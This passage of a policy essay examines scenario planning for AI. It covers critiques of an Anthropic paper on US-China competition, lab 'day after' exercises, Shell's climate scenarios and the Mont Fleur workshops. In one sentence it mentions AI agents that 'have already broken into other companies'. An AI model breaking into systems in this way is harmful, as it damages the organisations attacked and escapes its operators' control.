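The most detailed criticism came from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He disputes seven assumptions, including that there are only two scenarios. He doubts that China keeping pace in AI would readily lead to authoritarian repression around the world. He also doubts that the world divides into American and Chinese systems, since the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model.

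Ding's strongest argument is that armies absorb new technology slowly. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding checked the source cited for this and found a discussion of weapons development during the war in Ukraine. His own research found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows a similar path, the risk that chip controls speed up China's own chip industry matters much more, because China would have time to build that industry.

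He also questions whether a large American lead is safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race, by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams don't know how far along their rivals are. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when ability matters little to winning, but less dangerous when it matters a lot. The model is too simple to settle the question, but it shows that Anthropic needed to argue the point.

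Ding is less convincing when he jokes that artificial general intelligence is always two years away. A reader objected in the comments that he hadn't taken seriously the chance of rapid, massive improvement. Events have since favoured the reader, and by November Lifland and colleagues thought superintelligence before 2028 was a real possibility. But that forecast is about what AI can do, so it doesn't answer Ding's better argument about how long institutions take to use it.

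Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, agrees with Anthropic that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how China would react if America won the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In Anthropic's first scenario, Beijing spends more on chips and keeps trying to smuggle them, but never does anything drastic.

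Other critics questioned Anthropic's motive. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper closer to lobbying than to independent research. The Chinese state newspaper listed three commercial aims: making Chinese labs look weak, having Washington restrict them, and selling more American AI abroad. It also pointed out that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year. The newspaper has a motive too, since it belongs to the state that Anthropic accuses in the paper, and a policy that benefits Anthropic could still be right. The release date is better evidence that Anthropic wrote for lawmakers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic published the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating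 chip exports.

The September essay was criticized from opposite sides. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese state-backed tabloid called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Two days later, Leavy (2026) published *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, and each treats the essay as part of a contest that its own side must win. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks instead whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

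Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, has also written a pair of futures, with Anthropic as the villain. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he expects society to drift towards either communism or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies keep the best technology and everyone else makes do with feeble AI. He asks readers to guess which they would get if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. Liu's pair has the same defect as Anthropic's, because it leaves open only whether his own side's remedy, cheap and open AI, prevails.

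### The "day after" exercises and the cyber-doom script

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, is similarly suspicious of the private exercises that Curi reported in October. He thinks the AI labs are replaying a script from thirty years of American cybersecurity policy. Its premises are that a catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic, and that Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the story moves it sooner. Journalists then report that serious people are worried, and readers take the worry as evidence of the threat.

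Lawson says RAND named its exercises to capitalise on *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. America is now at war with Iran, and Lawson says cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Other exercises and dramas followed, including Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and *American Blackout*. Some were held in secret and some on live television, and a few were little more than advertising for security firms.

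Lawson's main claim is that a company uses such an exercise as fiction, to tell members of Congress a story it wants them to hear. Curi's reporting on the effort to educate Congress supports him, and lawmakers were the players in the war game that DiMolfetta covered.

His history is weaker evidence about the danger. Most crises that planners rehearse never happen, as expected of rare events, and one mistaken story about Iran is a poor guide to AI agents that have already broken into other companies. But a "day after" exercise does leave out an important future. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts consider the risks real but think testing and familiar security measures can largely control them. Players can't reach that future because the organisers have already decided that the defences failed.

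Lawson says it is important to think ahead and make contingency plans under uncertainty, and he agrees with Eisenhower that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He also credits political scientists with making war games more systematic. The practical case for preparing is strong, too. A drill could have exposed OpenAI's slow shutdown, and CISA's first exercise taught officials whom to call. Neither benefit requires believing that disaster is inevitable.

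One can tell the two uses apart by asking whether the company would still hold the exercise if no lawmaker ever heard about it. A shutdown drill easily passes this test, but a meeting about which laws Congress might pass and how to influence them does not.

### Shell's climate scenarios

Shell faced the same charge over climate change. For decades its planners had presented their scenarios without recommending one. In 2008 the company published two, Scramble and Blueprints, and said it preferred Blueprints, in which governments put a price on carbon emissions early. Ten years later it published Sky, in which global warming stays well below 2 degrees and the world reaches net-zero emissions in 2070.

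In Shell's Sky scenario, the world keeps using oil and gas for decades and builds about 10,000 large plants to capture and store carbon dioxide, or nearly four a week for fifty years. Fewer than 50 were operating in 2020. To hold warming to 1.5 degrees, Shell added a new forest about the size of Brazil to the scenario. Critics said that such scenarios helped the company justify further investment in fossil fuels. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Communications*, Robert Brecha and colleagues assessed scenarios from Shell, BP and the International Energy Agency with a single method and judged that only the agency's net-zero scenario was consistent with the Paris climate agreement.

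Shell replies that its scenarios are meant to stretch managers' thinking, and are neither forecasts nor its business plan. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked the warming under Sky and got about 1.75 degrees in 2100. So the arithmetic was sound by Shell's own definition of the goal, and Sky shouldn't be read as a promise about what Shell will build. But this doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because even an honest scenario can serve a company if readers never see the one it would rather not discuss.

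Shell's planners had written such a scenario in 1998. They imagined violent storms hitting the eastern United States in 2010, after which campaigners sued the government and the fossil fuel companies for ignoring what scientists had told them. The document was internal and drew wide public attention only in 2018. The planners had considered a future that hurt Shell, but the company later left it out of what it showed the public.

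### Mont Fleur

In 1991, while South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid, Pieter le Roux of the University of the Western Cape gathered 22 people at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. They included politicians from the African National Congress (ANC) and the rival Pan Africanist Congress, trade unionists, academics and business executives. A German political foundation and the Swiss development agency funded the workshops, and Shell lent one of its planners, Adam Kahane, to run them.

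The group met for three sessions of three days. It cut about thirty stories down to four, which answer three questions in turn:

- Do the parties negotiate a settlement? If not, the white government hides from reality, and the scenario is *Ostrich*.
- Is the transition quick and decisive? If not, a weak government satisfies nobody, in *Lame Duck*.
- Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? If not, it spends its way to a brief boom and then a crash, in *Icarus*.
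- If all three answers are yes, the country rises slowly and together, in *Flight of the Flamingos*.

People from the liberation movements helped to write one of the set's failures, *Icarus*, in which a popular black government ruins the economy through its good intentions. Anthropic would do something comparable if it published a future in which an American lab following Anthropic's advice caused a disaster.

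Two participants later ran economic policy, Trevor Manuel as finance minister and Tito Mboweni as governor of the central bank. From 1996 the government kept public spending under tight control, as a reader of *Icarus* might have advised. Manuel has said that Mont Fleur did not lead directly to that policy, but that some of it goes back there. International lenders and investors were urging the same caution, so the workshops may have changed little.

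Mixed authorship didn't remove the frame either. Patrick Bond argued in *Elite Transition* (2000) that scenario exercises in those years helped draw the liberation movement's leaders towards the economic policies that business preferred. Mont Fleur gives his argument some support, because the only one of its four scenarios in which the government spends freely ends in a crash. None of the four shows heavy spending on housing and schools paying for itself.

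### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence for mixed authorship is mostly testimony from participants. Kahane ran a similar exercise in Colombia in 1997, with guerrilla leaders joining by telephone, but the war continued for nearly two decades. Juan Manuel Santos, who helped organise it and signed the peace as president in 2016, spoke of it warmly. One transition that went fairly well and one peace that came very late can't show what the scenarios contributed. The experiment with one-sided briefings shows that what writers know shapes the scenarios they write, but not that mixed panels correct for this. A mixed panel also needs people who really disagree, which is hard to arrange when the same few experts advise several AI projects.

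Comparing rival scenario sets is an easier check, since their writers don't have to meet. The obvious rival to Anthropic's paper is *AI 2040*, in which America and China ban runaway intelligence explosions under a deal that each can verify. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that the economy still roughly doubles every year in this slowdown, and that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Reading Anthropic's set alongside *AI 2040* at least shows that the order of events is in dispute, since American superiority comes first and makes cooperation possible in Anthropic's set, while the agreement comes first in *AI 2040*.

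The AI Futures Project has doubts about the order of events in its own *AI 2040*. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it says it may be better to start with regulation inside America and extend it abroad later. It also thinks that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones.

In Phadnis and colleagues' port study, the scenario that experts had worked on swayed their judgements, which gives some support for reading more than one. But nobody showed that hearing the other scenarios improved those judgements. Adding futures also has a drawback, because it inflated the probabilities that Tetlock's experts gave.

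Publishing a scenario's assumptions has the best record as a check. Outsiders found faults in the *AI 2027* timeline model because the model was public. Readers of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios can see the rule that excludes a Chinese lead. Ding could challenge Anthropic's claim of "weeks" because the company had cited a source. Publishing assumptions, however, only helps readers check what the writers included. Critics corrected the dates in *AI 2027*, but the story kept the same two endings.

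Nobody seems to have compared scenario exercises run by outside facilitators with those run by insiders. The choice probably matters, because a game master's beliefs can decide how a game ends. An outsider hired by a lab still wants to be hired again. A contract could reduce that pressure by paying the facilitator in advance and letting them publish the report without the lab's approval.

The case for players from other countries rests partly on Green's experiments, in which students predicted disputes better by acting them out. Those students were not diplomats, so an American can usefully play Beijing, and including a player who can refuse is already an improvement on RAND's format. But an American will still play an American's idea of China. Players from Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia would add something different, since both of Anthropic's scenarios treat such countries mainly as markets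 for AI built elsewhere.

Members of the public have been tried least of all. They might be no better than officials at judging whether a model is dangerous, but they might well ask about jobs, schools or who pays for the electricity, which Brannen's four futures for OpenAI barely touch. A lab could test this with two workshops, one for people it chose and one for people somebody else drew by lot, including people from abroad. It would ask both groups the same question and publish both lists of futures. Any future that only the second group thought of would be one that the lab's choice of participants had left out.
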